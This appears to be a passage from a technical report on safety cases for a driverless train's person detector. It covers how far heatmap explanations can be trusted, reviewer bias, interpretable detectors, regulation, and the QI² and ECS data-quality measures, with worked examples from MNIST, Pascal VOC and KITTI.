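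One study used a fixed camera in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. A small convolutional network classified the images as showing a pedestrian, a dog walker, a cyclist or nobody, and was right on 80% of 110 daytime test images. At night it classified a distant pedestrian as a cyclist with 93% confidence, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the whole kerb. The researchers then found that several training photographs of cyclists showed a dark puddle along the kerb. They concluded that the network had probably mistaken the sharper shadows at night for water.

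This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by painting a puddle into a picture without a cyclist. The training photographs also often showed cyclists at the far end of the tunnel, where the pedestrian was standing, so the network may have used their position instead.

Another image gives a better reason for automation. The network correctly recognised a pedestrian with 98.9% confidence, but the pixels highlighted in the heatmap lay outside the box around the person. An ordinary test would count this as a success. Borg and colleagues suggest the software compare the heatmap with the labelled box and report a failure if they do not overlap. They had not built this check and did not compare two versions of a network.

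The researchers' software also averages the heatmaps of a whole test set. In the underpass, the average map showed high values in the top right corner, where the researchers found nothing relevant. Averaging works there because the camera does not move. On a train, the barrier appears in a different place in every frame, so the average would mostly show where objects tend to be. Lapuschkin and colleagues found, for instance, that the average heatmap for ships highlights the centre of the picture.

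A more useful check for a train would compare the two versions image by image. Suppose the average share of relevance inside the person's box falls from 62% to 58% on the same 400 images, and the per-image differences in that share have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error is $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$ point, so a drop of four points is unlikely to come from the choice of images. The developer would still need to measure how much the average varies when the same network is retrained from another random start, and set the alarm threshold above that.

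The average can also miss a dangerous change. If the share falls from 62% to zero in 2% of the images because the new version relies entirely on barriers there, the overall average drops by only 1.2 points. Counting the images in which the share has collapsed would reveal more. The comparison is also valid only if the architecture stays the same. In the traffic-sign study, replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-Small lowered the Kernel SHAP share by 8 points on identical data, more than three times the effect of the typical surroundings on either network.

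Borg and colleagues planned to try the method next on an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians. In 2022, Borg and other colleagues published a safety case for such a brake, but it did not use explanations of the network's outputs. The heatmap check is therefore a reasonable idea for finding regressions during development, but there is little evidence yet of how many it would catch.

### Predicting failures

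A heatmap might also serve as a warning while the vehicle is moving. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) studied PilotNet, a network that calculates a steering angle from a camera image. They trained a second network to estimate, from PilotNet's heatmap alone, how far wrong the angle would be. To give it enough errors to learn from, they made the training heatmaps with a deliberately under-trained PilotNet.

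An error of more than five degrees counted as unsafe. On gentle curves, the predictor given heatmaps recognised 42% of the unsafe cases, compared with 18% for a predictor given the camera images. On medium curves the figures were 56% and 51%, and on sharp curves both predictors recognised 68%. The heatmap contains only information that is already in the image and the network, so its advantage must be that it makes the relevant information easier to learn from a small data set, in this case 54,000 frames.

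Mohseni and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not report false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because a predictor that always gave a warning would recognise every unsafe case. If a network failed on one frame in 1,000, and a predictor caught 68% of the failures but also gave a warning on 5% of the good frames, it would give about 73 false alarms for every correct one, too many for a train to brake each time and still make progress.

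Later work had better results in simulation. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) treated unusual heatmaps as a sign of unexpected conditions. In tests with bad weather, poor light and deliberately damaged networks, its monitor predicted 98% of the failures up to three seconds ahead. Here too, the network steered a car rather than detecting objects.

The approach has had more trouble with object detectors. Kolb (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Object Detection Error Analysis in Automated Driving*, trained a second model to imitate a detector's pattern of mistakes. There were too few examples of each type of error, and the model memorised them without learning their causes. This problem gets worse as detectors improve, because they make fewer errors to learn from. When a detector misses a person completely, there is also no detection to explain, so a safety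 case should not rely on heatmaps as a warning.

### Location without a cause

A heatmap shows which pixels are relevant, and the assessor has to infer which feature of those pixels the network used. Assessors could do this for the source tag because it was small, visible and far from the horse. But the colour cast in the tissue images covers the same pixels as the cancer cells, so a map that highlights the tissue looks correct whether the network uses the shape of the cells or the colour that one hospital's equipment produces.

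Railway images contain similar overlaps. If most people on the tracks in the training data are workers in orange vests, the detector may learn to rely on the colour orange. Its heatmaps would highlight the person's upper body, as an assessor would hope, but the detector could still miss a trespasser in a grey coat. No location-based check would detect the problem, because the relevance would lie entirely within the bounding box.

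In his thesis, Kolb similarly found that heatmaps alone could not show whether or how a feature caused detection errors. He used the language model Gemini to name the features that the heatmaps highlighted, then compared how often each feature occurred in correct and incorrect detections. This narrowed down the possible causes, and he found a concrete cause for one type of error by examining it manually.

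### What 300 clean maps show

Delzer and Bender point out that a network with a shortcut can produce good-looking maps for every image that does not contain the shortcut feature. How much a set of good-looking maps proves therefore depends on how the images were sampled.

Suppose the network relies on a shortcut in a fraction $p$ of all images in the operational design domain. If an engineer draws $n$ images at random and every heatmap is clean, the probability of this result was $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence satisfies

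$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After reviewing 300 clean maps, the engineer can claim that the network relies on a visible shortcut in at most 0.99% of images. To lower this bound to one in 10,000, someone would have to review about 30,000 maps.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. If the 300 images come from ten journeys and the frames within each journey are nearly identical, the sample is effectively closer to ten images, for which the bound is 26%.

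The images must also cover the places where the shortcut could occur. If only six of the 300 photographs show level crossings, the engineer can use those six clean maps to rule out only a shortcut rate above 39% at crossings. Fixing the number of images for each condition beforehand is better than drawing 300 images from the whole line.

The bound $p$ also requires reviewers to notice every shortcut that a map shows. If they notice only a fraction $d$, the bound rises to roughly $p/d$. For example, if reviewers miss half of the shortcuts, 300 clean maps support a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

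None of these bounds is a failure rate. A network may use the barrier and still detect the person without it, or it may fail for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. The bounds therefore cannot be used in a calculation like the one for the freight train.

### Reviewers and their expectations

Reviewers have no reference map to compare a heatmap with. Labelled test images show where the person is, but nobody knows in advance which parts of the person, or how much of the surroundings, a correct detector should use. There is also no agreed pass mark, and the traffic-sign results suggest why one would be hard to set. If at least 70% had to fall on the sign, ResNet-50 would pass and ConvNeXt-Small would fail with both Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. ConvNeXt-Tiny, trained with random surroundings, would pass with Grad-CAM but fail with Kernel SHAP. All three networks classify more than 99.7% of the frontal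 test images correctly.

So people usually have to make the judgement, and experiments show mixed results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) report the most encouraging one, an early experiment, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first. After seeing which parts of the images it had used, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause of the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

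In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether LRP heatmaps help people predict a network's answers. The 64 participants studied examples of the network's answers and then predicted its answers for new images. Those who had seen the heatmaps were right in 60.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for those who had not. The maps helped participants notice some features the network responded to, but barely helped them anticipate its behaviour, as an assessor must.

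Heatmaps can make decisions worse. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021), Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge a classifier's answers. Heatmaps helped no more than similar training photographs did. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

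For a safety argument, the most important shortcuts are those that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanation methods on such shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The methods did badly when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the shortcut was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. The maps also sometimes suggested a shortcut that the network did not use.

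People tend to read a heatmap as confirmation of what they already believe. A reviewer who expects a good detector accepts a bright patch near the person, while a reviewer looking for a fault can find one, as perhaps happened with the puddle in Helsingborg. A developer can measure this weakness by mixing in maps from a network trained with a known shortcut, without telling the reviewers which maps these are. If the reviewers find 16 of 20 such maps, their estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few maps the true rate could be as low as 60%. At 60%, the bound from 300 clean maps rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The planted shortcuts should be as hard to spot as the ones the developer fears, or the measured rate will be too high.

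### Scores, concepts and interpretable networks

Supporters of heatmaps have answers to several of these objections. One is to average scores over many maps instead of relying on someone's impression of a few. In the traffic-sign study, which used 16,400 images, the 95% confidence interval for the Kernel SHAP share extended at most 0.35 percentage points on either side, so the researchers could detect an effect of two or three points that no reviewer would see. But the average still measures only location, so it would not detect the orange vest however many images were used.

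Concept-based explanations address this weakness. For example, L-CRP helped its developers find that YOLOv6 used dog channels to detect frisbees. An engineer who finds a channel for orange fabric can switch it off and measure how many people the detector then misses, although "orange fabric" is still a person's guess at what the channel represents.

A more radical approach is to build the network so that the reasons for its outputs are easier to inspect. Feifel (2025) does this for detecting pedestrians from a car in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis defended at the University of Oldenburg in December 2025. He regards heatmaps as useful for understanding a trained network but too limited to explain it as a whole.

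His concept-based detector looks for body parts. At each position in the image, the network computes a list of features $z$ and compares it with a reference list $x^l$ for each body part $l$, using the squared distance

$$\Delta^l = \sum_k (z_k - x^l_k)^2$$

The network outputs "head" if the features are close to the reference for "head". For example, the features $(0.9, 0.1)$ have a squared distance of 0.02 from a head reference at $(1, 0)$ and 1.62 from a leg reference at $(0, 1)$. During training, extra loss terms pull features of the same body part together and push those of different parts apart.

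Feifel can then measure how well the features are separated. One such measure, the silhouette coefficient, uses the average distance $a$ to features of the same part and the average distance $b$ to those of the nearest other part:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the coefficient is 0.75. A value near 1 means that the parts form clearly separate groups. Unlike a heatmap, the coefficient gives the developer a number that is part of the network's own calculation and that training can optimize directly.

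The approach is attractive for a safety case because an assessor can check against labels whether the detector found a head and two legs. But the features at a position depend on a whole patch of the image, so the "head" features may still contain information about the background. Well-separated groups in the test data also do not guarantee that a new object, such as a round signal lamp, will fall outside the "head" group. Feifel limits the evidence to the predefined environment in which he measured it.

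Feifel's thesis includes a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top goal that pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate. The argument rests on tests of the pedestrians most relevant to the car, on the interpretable design, and on the transfer from synthetic to real images. Feifel leaves other detection errors, robustness and uncertainty unresolved. He also gives lower priority to people in the far background, which is suitable for a car but not for a train.

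### What standards and the law require

For road vehicles, the most relevant document on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. It calls for an assurance argument with evidence from the whole life of the AI system. It treats explainability as one of several properties, such as robustness, that can matter for safety, but does not prescribe a heatmap method or a pass mark. It does not apply to trains, though a railway developer could borrow its structure.

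The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. A heatmap could help meet either requirement, but neither article requires one. Both articles also concern the people who operate the system, whereas a safety case has to convince an assessor before the system is used.

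The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

However, neither date brings the duties into force directly for a driverless regional train. Section B of Annex I lists the directive on rail interoperability, and Article 2 of the Act exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all its provisions, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 106 amends the rail directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts future rail rules on AI safety components. Railway law could therefore come to require explainability,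 but the Act sets no date for this. Until then, the developer and the assessor decide whether heatmaps belong in the safety case.

### A place for heatmaps in the safety case

The safety case for the driverless train had no evidence for one sub-goal, that the detector's output depends on the person and not on the surroundings. The traffic-sign study suggests wording this sub-goal more carefully, since some use of the surroundings is legitimate. In the fragment below, tests that change the surroundings support the main claim, and heatmaps support the narrower claim that the developer has searched properly for shortcuts worth testing.

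- Sub-goal 2: the detector finds people on the track equally reliably, within a margin fixed beforehand, when surroundings that vary along the line are changed or absent.
- Context: one named version of the detector; the written operational design domain; the heatmap method, its rules and its layer, all fixed before the review.
- Strategy: search for possible shortcuts, then test each one by changing the images.
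- Sub-goal 2.1: no shortcut on the list lowers the detection rate by more than the margin.
- Solution for sub-goal 2.1: detection rates on matched images with and without each feature, such as barriers, masts and orange vests, reported separately for distant people.
- Sub-goal 2.2: the list contains the shortcuts that a reasonable search would find.
- Solutions for sub-goal 2.2: an analysis of which features occur together in the training data; a review of at least 300 independent heatmaps for each main condition; groups of similar heatmaps, each examined by a person.
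- Assumption: people whom the detector missed entirely, and who therefore have no ordinary heatmap, are covered by a separate analysis of missed detections.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a safety argument. The developer should list each defeater with the evidence that would address it.

| Defeater | Evidence needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| The heatmaps do not reflect what this detector computes | Faithfulness tests on the same detector, including a copy trained with a known shortcut |
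| The shortcut lies on the person, like an orange vest | Concept-based maps, and tests with changed clothing |
| The images come from too few journeys or omit a condition | A sampling plan with independent images for each condition |
| The reviewers overlook shortcuts | Their detection rate on planted examples, included in the bound |
| The developer has retrained the detector since the review | A repeat of the image tests and a new review of the maps |

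If one of these defeaters remains unanswered, sub-goal 2.2 loses support and the list of shortcuts may be incomplete. The detection rates measured under sub-goal 2.1 remain valid for the features the developer tested.

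## Two data quality measures, QI² and ECS

Image tests and heatmap reviews examine the trained network, but some of its faults come from the training data. Suppose an annotator labelled photographs of crouching track workers as signal posts, and the network learned the error. LRP would correctly assign the relevance for "signal post" to the worker's body, but the map alone would not show that the labels were wrong. Isolated examples cause a similar problem. If the data contain a single photograph of a wheelchair user at a crossing, the network may recognise it by an accidental detail. A heatmap could highlight that detail without showing that the network had no other example to learn from. Steffens and Ramiréz-Agudelo (2024) describe the same hazard in *Data Quality as a Development Aspect of Save AI*, where road signs are missing or wrongly labelled in an automated car's training data.

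Some tools check the data against fixed rules. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Data Quality Evaluation Tool*, for instance, uses IoU to find overlapping boxes and image hashes (short fingerprints of a picture) to find duplicates. Such rules find only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. QI² and ECS instead compare each example with its neighbours, on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar outputs.

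### Origins in QUEEN

Both measures belong to QUEEN, a procedure for developing neural networks with quality checks at every step. Waschulzik presented it in his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Qualitätsgesicherte effiziente Entwicklung vorwärtsgerichteter künstlicher neuronaler Netze mit überwachtem Lernen (QUEEN)* (1999). His earlier work, *Quality Assurance and Increased Efficiency in Medical Projects with Neural Networks* (Waschulzik, Brauer and colleagues, 1995), covers a structured development method for medical networks. *Quality Assured Efficient Engineering of Feedforward Neural Networks with Supervised Learning (QUEEN)* (Waschulzik, Brauer and colleagues, 2000) evaluates QUEEN on a database of diabetes cases. Geerkens and Sieberichs credit QUEEN with anticipating central elements of today's machine-learning engineering.

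Under QUEEN, developers simplify a task by preprocessing the data before the network receives them. Quality indicators then measure how much simpler the task has become. Waschulzik, by then at Siemens Mobility, and three researchers in Düsseldorf described two of these indicators in *QI2* (Geerkens, Sieberichs and colleagues, 2023) and *ECS* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2023). The journal *AI and Ethics* published a version of *QI2* with the same formulas and results (Geerkens, Sieberichs and colleagues, 2024).

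### QI²: how evenly outputs follow inputs

QI² stands for "integrated quality indicator". It starts with a data set $P$ in which every point has an input, such as an image, and an output, such as a label. For each pair of points $x$, the developer computes an input distance $d_{RI}(x)$ and an output distance $d_{RO}(x)$, which may use different formulas. To make them comparable, QI² divides each distance by its average over the set $P^2$ of all pairs:

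$$d_{NRI}(x) = \frac{d_{RI}(x)}{\frac{1}{|P^2|}\sum_{y \in P^2} d_{RI}(y)}$$

The output distances give $d_{NRO}$ in the same way. The indicator is the average squared difference between the two:

$$QI^2R(P) = \frac{1}{|P^2|} \sum_{x \in P^2} \left( d_{NRI}(x) - d_{NRO}(x) \right)^2$$

The set $P^2$ contains every pair in both orders and each point paired with itself, so 100 points give 10,000 pairs. If the output distance is always proportional to the input distance, the result is 0. Geerkens and colleagues state that normally distributed random data with one input and one output have a value of 1. For independent normal values, however, their formula gives $\pi - 2$, or about 1.14. It gives exactly 1 for independent values distributed uniformly over an interval. A developer who uses 1 as the limit for "more complex than random" should therefore check which distribution that limit assumes.

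One number for the whole data set does not show where the problems are. QI² therefore repeats the calculation for each point $p_i$ together with its $k$ nearest neighbours, for increasing $k$:

$$mlqi^2_{i,k}(P) = QI^2R\left( KNN(P, p_i, k) \right)$$

These values form a matrix with a row for every point and a column for every neighbourhood size. To make it readable, the method sorts each column's values into bins and plots how full each bin $v$ is:

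$$hlqi^2_{v,k} = \sum_i I(mlqi^2_{i,k}, v)\, b_{i,k}, \qquad shlqi^2_{v,k} = \left( \frac{hlqi^2_{v,k}}{\sum_s hlqi^2_{s,k}} \right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the value falls into bin $v$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $b_{i,k}$ is 0 if an earlier point had exactly the same neighbourhood, so that no neighbourhood counts twice. The exponent $\gamma$ only makes faint areas of the plot visible. The result is the scaled histogram of local QI² (SHLQI²). An engineer can select a region of it to see which data points lie there.

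The plot looks different for classification because many output distances are zero. If every point in a neighbourhood has the same label, the average output distance is zero too, and the software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by it. The value then depends only on the inputs and usually lies between 1 and 2. If one of $n$ points has a different label, and different labels have a distance of 1, the average output distance is $2(n-1)/n^2$. The average square of the normalised output distances is then

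$$\frac{n^2}{2(n-1)}$$

which is 13.5 for 26 points and 50.5 for 100. This term makes up most of the indicator, so the curve of a neighbourhood with one odd label rises steeply as the neighbourhood grows. When a second odd label enters, the term drops to about 26, because the average output distance has nearly doubled. The height of a peak therefore shows how large the uniform group around the odd label is, and not how serious the error is.

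### ECS: four kinds of pair

ECS, for "equivalent class sets", also uses the two distances but only asks whether each is small or large. The developer sets a threshold $\delta_{in}$ for inputs and $\delta_{out}$ for outputs, either as absolute values or as a percentage of the largest distance in the data. Every pair then belongs to one of four sets:

$$\begin{aligned}
ECS_{EE} &= \{x : d_{RI}(x) \le \delta_{in},\ d_{RO}(x) \le \delta_{out}\} \\
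ECS_{EU} &= \{x : d_{RI}(x) \le \delta_{in},\ d_{RO}(x) > \delta_{out}\} \\
ECS_{UE} &= \{x : d_{RI}(x) > \delta_{in},\ d_{RO}(x) \le \delta_{out}\} \\
ECS_{UU} &= \{x : d_{RI}(x) > \delta_{in},\ d_{RO}(x) > \delta_{out}\}
\end{aligned}$$

The first letter refers to the input and the second to the output, where E means a small distance and U a large one. For classification, setting $\delta_{out} = 0$ means that any difference between labels counts as large.

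For each point, the method draws four curves, one per set, by going through the point's neighbours from nearest to farthest. At each neighbour, the curve for the set that contains the pair of point and neighbour rises by one. An early rise in $ECS_{EU}$ indicates an outlier, a point whose neighbours look similar but have different labels. An early rise in $ECS_{UE}$ or $ECS_{UU}$ indicates an isolated point with few similar examples. A steady rise in $ECS_{EE}$ indicates a local group in which similar inputs share a label.

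### Six points, one of them mislabelled

As an example, six image crops are each described by a single number. Crops A, B and C show people and have the values 0, 1 and 3. Crops D, E and F show signal posts and have the values 10, 11 and 13. The output distance between two crops is 0 if their labels are the same and 1 if they differ.

If all the labels are correct, $QI^2R$ is 0.12. If an annotator mislabels B as a signal post, the average input distance over the 36 pairs is still $204/36 = 5.67$, and the average output distance is $16/36 = 0.44$. For the pair A and B, the normalised input distance is $1/5.67 = 0.18$ and the normalised output distance is $1/0.44 = 2.25$, so this pair contributes $(0.18 - 2.25)^2 = 4.3$ to the sum. The indicator, which is the average contribution over all the pairs, rises to 1.17.

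The local values for the neighbourhoods of B are:

| Number of neighbours $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B labelled correctly | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| B mislabelled | 0.00 | 1.75 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.17 |

With one neighbour of a different class, both normalised distances are equal and the value is 0. Geerkens and colleagues use this to find outliers in classification data. They look for a low value at $k = 1$ followed by a steep rise between 5 and 25 neighbours. Points on the boundary between two classes also start low, but their neighbourhoods stay mixed and the steep rise does not occur. (Six points are too few to produce the rise.)

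However, A and C have the same values as the mislabelled B at every $k$, because B is the nearest neighbour of each and the larger neighbourhoods are identical. QI² treats all the pairs in a neighbourhood alike, so it can show that a nearby label is odd but not always which point has that label.

ECS does separate them. With $\delta_{in}$ at 0.3 times the largest distance, or 3.9, and counting each of the 15 pairs of different points once, the sets contain:

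| Set | All labels correct | B mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| $ECS_{EE}$ | 6 | 4 |
| $ECS_{EU}$ | 0 | 2 |
| $ECS_{UE}$ | 0 | 3 |
| $ECS_{UU}$ | 9 | 6 |

Both pairs in $ECS_{EU}$ contain B. Both of B's close neighbours have a different label from B, while A and C each have one such neighbour out of two. In an artificial set of 1,000 points, Sieberichs and colleagues flagged points with a different label from more than 70% of their 100 nearest neighbours. The same threshold would flag only B here.

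If the input threshold depends on the largest distance, a single outlier can distort it. Adding a seventh point at 100 would raise the threshold from 3.9 to 30, so every pair among the original six would count as similar.

### What the measures found in MNIST

Both papers tested their method on the training set of MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They measured the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between their pixel values, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.

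To find outliers with ECS, Sieberichs and colleagues set $\delta_{in}$ to 0.75 times the largest distance and looked at each image's 200 nearest neighbours. They counted an image as an outlier if more than 180 of these were similar in input but had a different label. With ten digits, about 180 of 200 random neighbours would have a different label, so the rule selects images whose neighbours differ in label more often than chance. It found 804 outliers. Nine of them, drawn at random, all looked strange, and most could pass for another digit.

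Sieberichs and colleagues suggest that removing such images could improve the data. This is risky in a safety application, because an unusual image is not necessarily wrong. A survey of label errors that the same group cites in later work estimated an error rate of 0.15% for MNIST, or about 90 of the 60,000 labels, so most of the 804 outliers are probably correctly labelled but badly written. The railway equivalent might be people in unusual postures, whom the detector needs to learn to recognise. The rule can also flag correct images of rare classes. If a data set contained only 15 wheelchair users, each would share a label with at most 14 of the 200 neighbours, leaving at least 186 with different labels. ECS would flag every wheelchair user whose neighbours were close enough.

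The search for isolated points found 129 images in $ECS_{UE}$ and 132 in $ECS_{UU}$ with fewer than 200 close neighbours, and most images appeared in both lists. Many were digits drawn with unusually thick strokes, which change many pixels. One isolated "4" still had mostly other fours as its nearest neighbours, so the distance partly reflected its shape.

With QI², Geerkens and colleagues examined neighbourhoods of up to 3,000 images. The values peaked at about 1,100, which fits a group of roughly 2,200 images with one odd label. They show examples of outliers but do not report how many there were. Both papers counted the images that lie in local groups with a single label:

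| Group size | Images found with QI² | Images found with ECS, allowing 5 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,405 | 38,383 |
| 200 | 16,769 | 27,351 |
| 300 | 12,743 | not reported |
| 500 | 8,230 | 14,745 |
| 1,000 | 2,919 | 7,851 |
| 1,500 | not reported | 4,329 |

Allowing five exceptions more than doubles the count for groups of 1,000, because one odd image affects the neighbourhoods of all the images around it.

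The largest groups consisted mainly of ones, zeros and sixes. Only two of the nines had 300 nearest neighbours that were all nines. UMAP, a common method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, shows the nines as one cluster, so an engineer who relied on the drawing would overestimate how well separated they are. Geerkens and colleagues write that almost every zero, one and two has 300 neighbours of its own class, but these three classes contain about 18,000 images, and the table lists only 12,743 such images for all ten classes.

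### Turning a result into a requirement

A safety case needs a criterion that the data can pass or fail. Geerkens and colleagues propose a requirement to check the label of every potential outlier that the histogram shows in neighbourhoods of 10 to 50 examples. This range could depend on the safety integrity level, the grade that safety standards assign to a function based on how much risk it must reduce. For ECS, a requirement could set the minimum number of examples or the maximum number of outliers in a group.

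The proposal is practical because people check only a small part of the data and an assessor can verify that they did. Reviewers should examine the flagged images rather than delete them automatically. In the six-point example, the reviewer would look at A and C as well as B, which takes a little time but does no harm.

Groups of similar errors are more dangerous, because each error makes the others look correct. If two consecutive video frames have the same wrong label, each is probably the other's nearest neighbour. The local QI² at $k = 1$ is then 2 instead of 0, and the outlier rule misses both. The ECS rule for MNIST can detect larger groups, but it would miss 21 nearly identical frames with the same wrong label. Each would have 20 neighbours with the same label and 180 with different labels, and the rule requires more than 180 with different labels. At 25 frames per second, 21 frames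 are less than a second of video. A developer should therefore compare frames from different journeys, or keep only one frame from each scene before computing the measures.

Neighbourhood measures also cannot detect a shortcut that agrees with the labels. If every photograph of a person contains a level-crossing barrier, similar images have the same label and the data score well.

### Everything depends on the distance

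Both measures assume that the input distance between images with the same meaning is small. Euclidean distance between pixels works on MNIST because the digits are centred and grey on a plain background, but Sieberichs and colleagues acknowledge that it usually performs badly on images.

A single row of eight pixels shows why. If a person appears as two white pixels on a black background, the row is $(0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0)$. When the person moves two pixels to the right, the row becomes $(0,0,0,0,1,1,0,0)$, and its distance from the first row is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The distance from the first row to an empty track, which is eight zeros, is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. By this measure, a photograph of a person is closer to one of an empty track than to one of the same person slightly further along, so both QI² and ECS could report a label problem where there is none.

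High-dimensional data pose a further difficulty because distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. This is why ECS needed a threshold of 0.75 on MNIST, compared with 0.3 on the artificial points. *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) lists the choice of metric and the number of dimensions as influences on its own index, which uses distances to measure how much classes mix.

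Geerkens and colleagues suggest SSIM for images. SSIM measures similarity, so a developer has to convert it into a distance first, such as $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$. A developer can also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes for an image. Neither distance is always better. *A High-Accuracy SSIM-based Scoring System for Coin Die Link Identification* (2025) compares images of coins to find those struck from the same die, and there an SSIM-based distance clearly beat a distance between features from the pretrained network VGG11. This ranking may well reverse for a detector of people on a railway, because people differ in posture, size and clothing, while coins differ in fine relief. QI² and ECS can also compare the activations inside the network under test.

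Geerkens and colleagues mention computing the output distance by treating class numbers as ordinary values. If "person" is 1, "signal post" is 2 and "barrier" is 3, confusing a person with a barrier would then count twice as much as confusing a person with a signal post, only because of the numbering. QI² avoids this problem if the output distance is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different labels, and ECS avoids it if $\delta_{out} = 0$.

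### Several boxes in one image

A photograph for training an object detector may contain several labelled boxes or none, so it has no single label to compare with its neighbours. One solution is to cut out each box and treat it as a separate image. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), Sieberichs, Geerkens, Braun and Waschulzik, joined by Viswanathan Ramesh of Goethe University Frankfurt, tested how well this works. They adapted SimiFeat, an existing method for classification data, rather than using QI² or ECS. Like them, SimiFeat looks for labels that are inconsistent with their neighbours.

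SimiFeat computes an embedding for each crop and finds its ten nearest neighbours. The shares of the classes among these neighbours form a vector $\hat y$. The score for a crop with label $j$ is the cosine similarity between $\hat y$ and the vector $e_j$, which has a 1 for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{\hat y^{T} e_j}{\lVert \hat y \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

If seven neighbours are people and three are signal posts, a crop labelled "person" scores $0.7/\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.92$, and one labelled "signal post" scores 0.39. A statistical estimate of the share of each class that is mislabelled then sets the threshold below which the method flags a crop. The method needs no training on the data set, and processing more than 43,000 boxes took between 5 and 16 minutes.

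Sieberichs and colleagues compared five embedding networks, namely ResNet-34, two versions of CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and two of DINO, which learned from images without labels. On a cleaned version of Pascal VOC 2012, they introduced three kinds of error. Symmetric noise replaces labels with random other ones, asymmetric noise replaces them with the next class in a fixed order, and positional noise moves the corners of the boxes. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged boxes that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong boxes that the method flags):

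$$F1 = \frac{2}{\mathrm{precision}^{-1} + \mathrm{recall}^{-1}}$$

With 40% symmetric noise, F1 reached about 0.95 for the CLIP and DINO networks. With asymmetric noise, it fell to about 0.6 once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. Nearly half of the boxes show people, and the noise changed many of their labels to "potted plant", a rare class. Most "potted plant" labels were then wrong, and the estimator incorrectly applied a similar error rate to people.

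Positional errors were much harder to find. Even when 40% of the boxes had an IoU of only 0.4 with the correct box, the method missed many of these errors. ResNet-34, the weakest network for wrong labels, did well here, and the largest DINO network did worst. An embedding that can identify a person from any crop is good for finding wrong labels, but for the same reason it barely changes when the box cuts off the legs. This is a serious gap if a train estimates distance from the lower edge of the box.

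The high F1 scores also depend on unrealistically high error rates. On the cleaned data, the largest DINO network flagged 1,794 boxes, of which 39 had real errors. If 1% of the labels (432) were wrong and the method found them all, but raised about as many false alarms as on the cleaned data, its precision would be 20% and its F1 score 0.33.

Sieberichs and colleagues therefore also searched for existing errors in KITTI, an automated driving dataset of street scenes with 51,853 boxes, and inspected every flagged box by hand. In the table, "real errors" are wrong labels, badly placed boxes and other faults, such as boxes with no visible object.

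| Embedding network | VOC 2012 (cleaned), flagged | Real errors | KITTI, flagged | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 4,671 | 48 | 5,062 | 984 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 2,696 | 38 | 4,272 | 938 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 1,954 | 40 | 3,637 | 909 |
| DINO-ViT-S/16 | 2,440 | 42 | 2,722 | 658 |
| DINOv2-ViT-L/14 | 1,794 | 39 | 2,491 | 649 |

Together, the five networks found 1,722 different errors in KITTI, or 3.3% of all its boxes. No single network found more than 655 of the 1,195 wrong labels, so a developer should use several. All but 100 of these labels were "Don't Care", which KITTI uses for regions with unlabelled or ambiguous objects. Of the 234 pedestrian boxes that CLIP-ViT-B/32 flagged, 45 had real errors, 23 of them in the position of the box. Many of the false alarms were correctly labelled objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. Nobody checked the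 boxes that no network flagged, so the total number of errors in KITTI is unknown.

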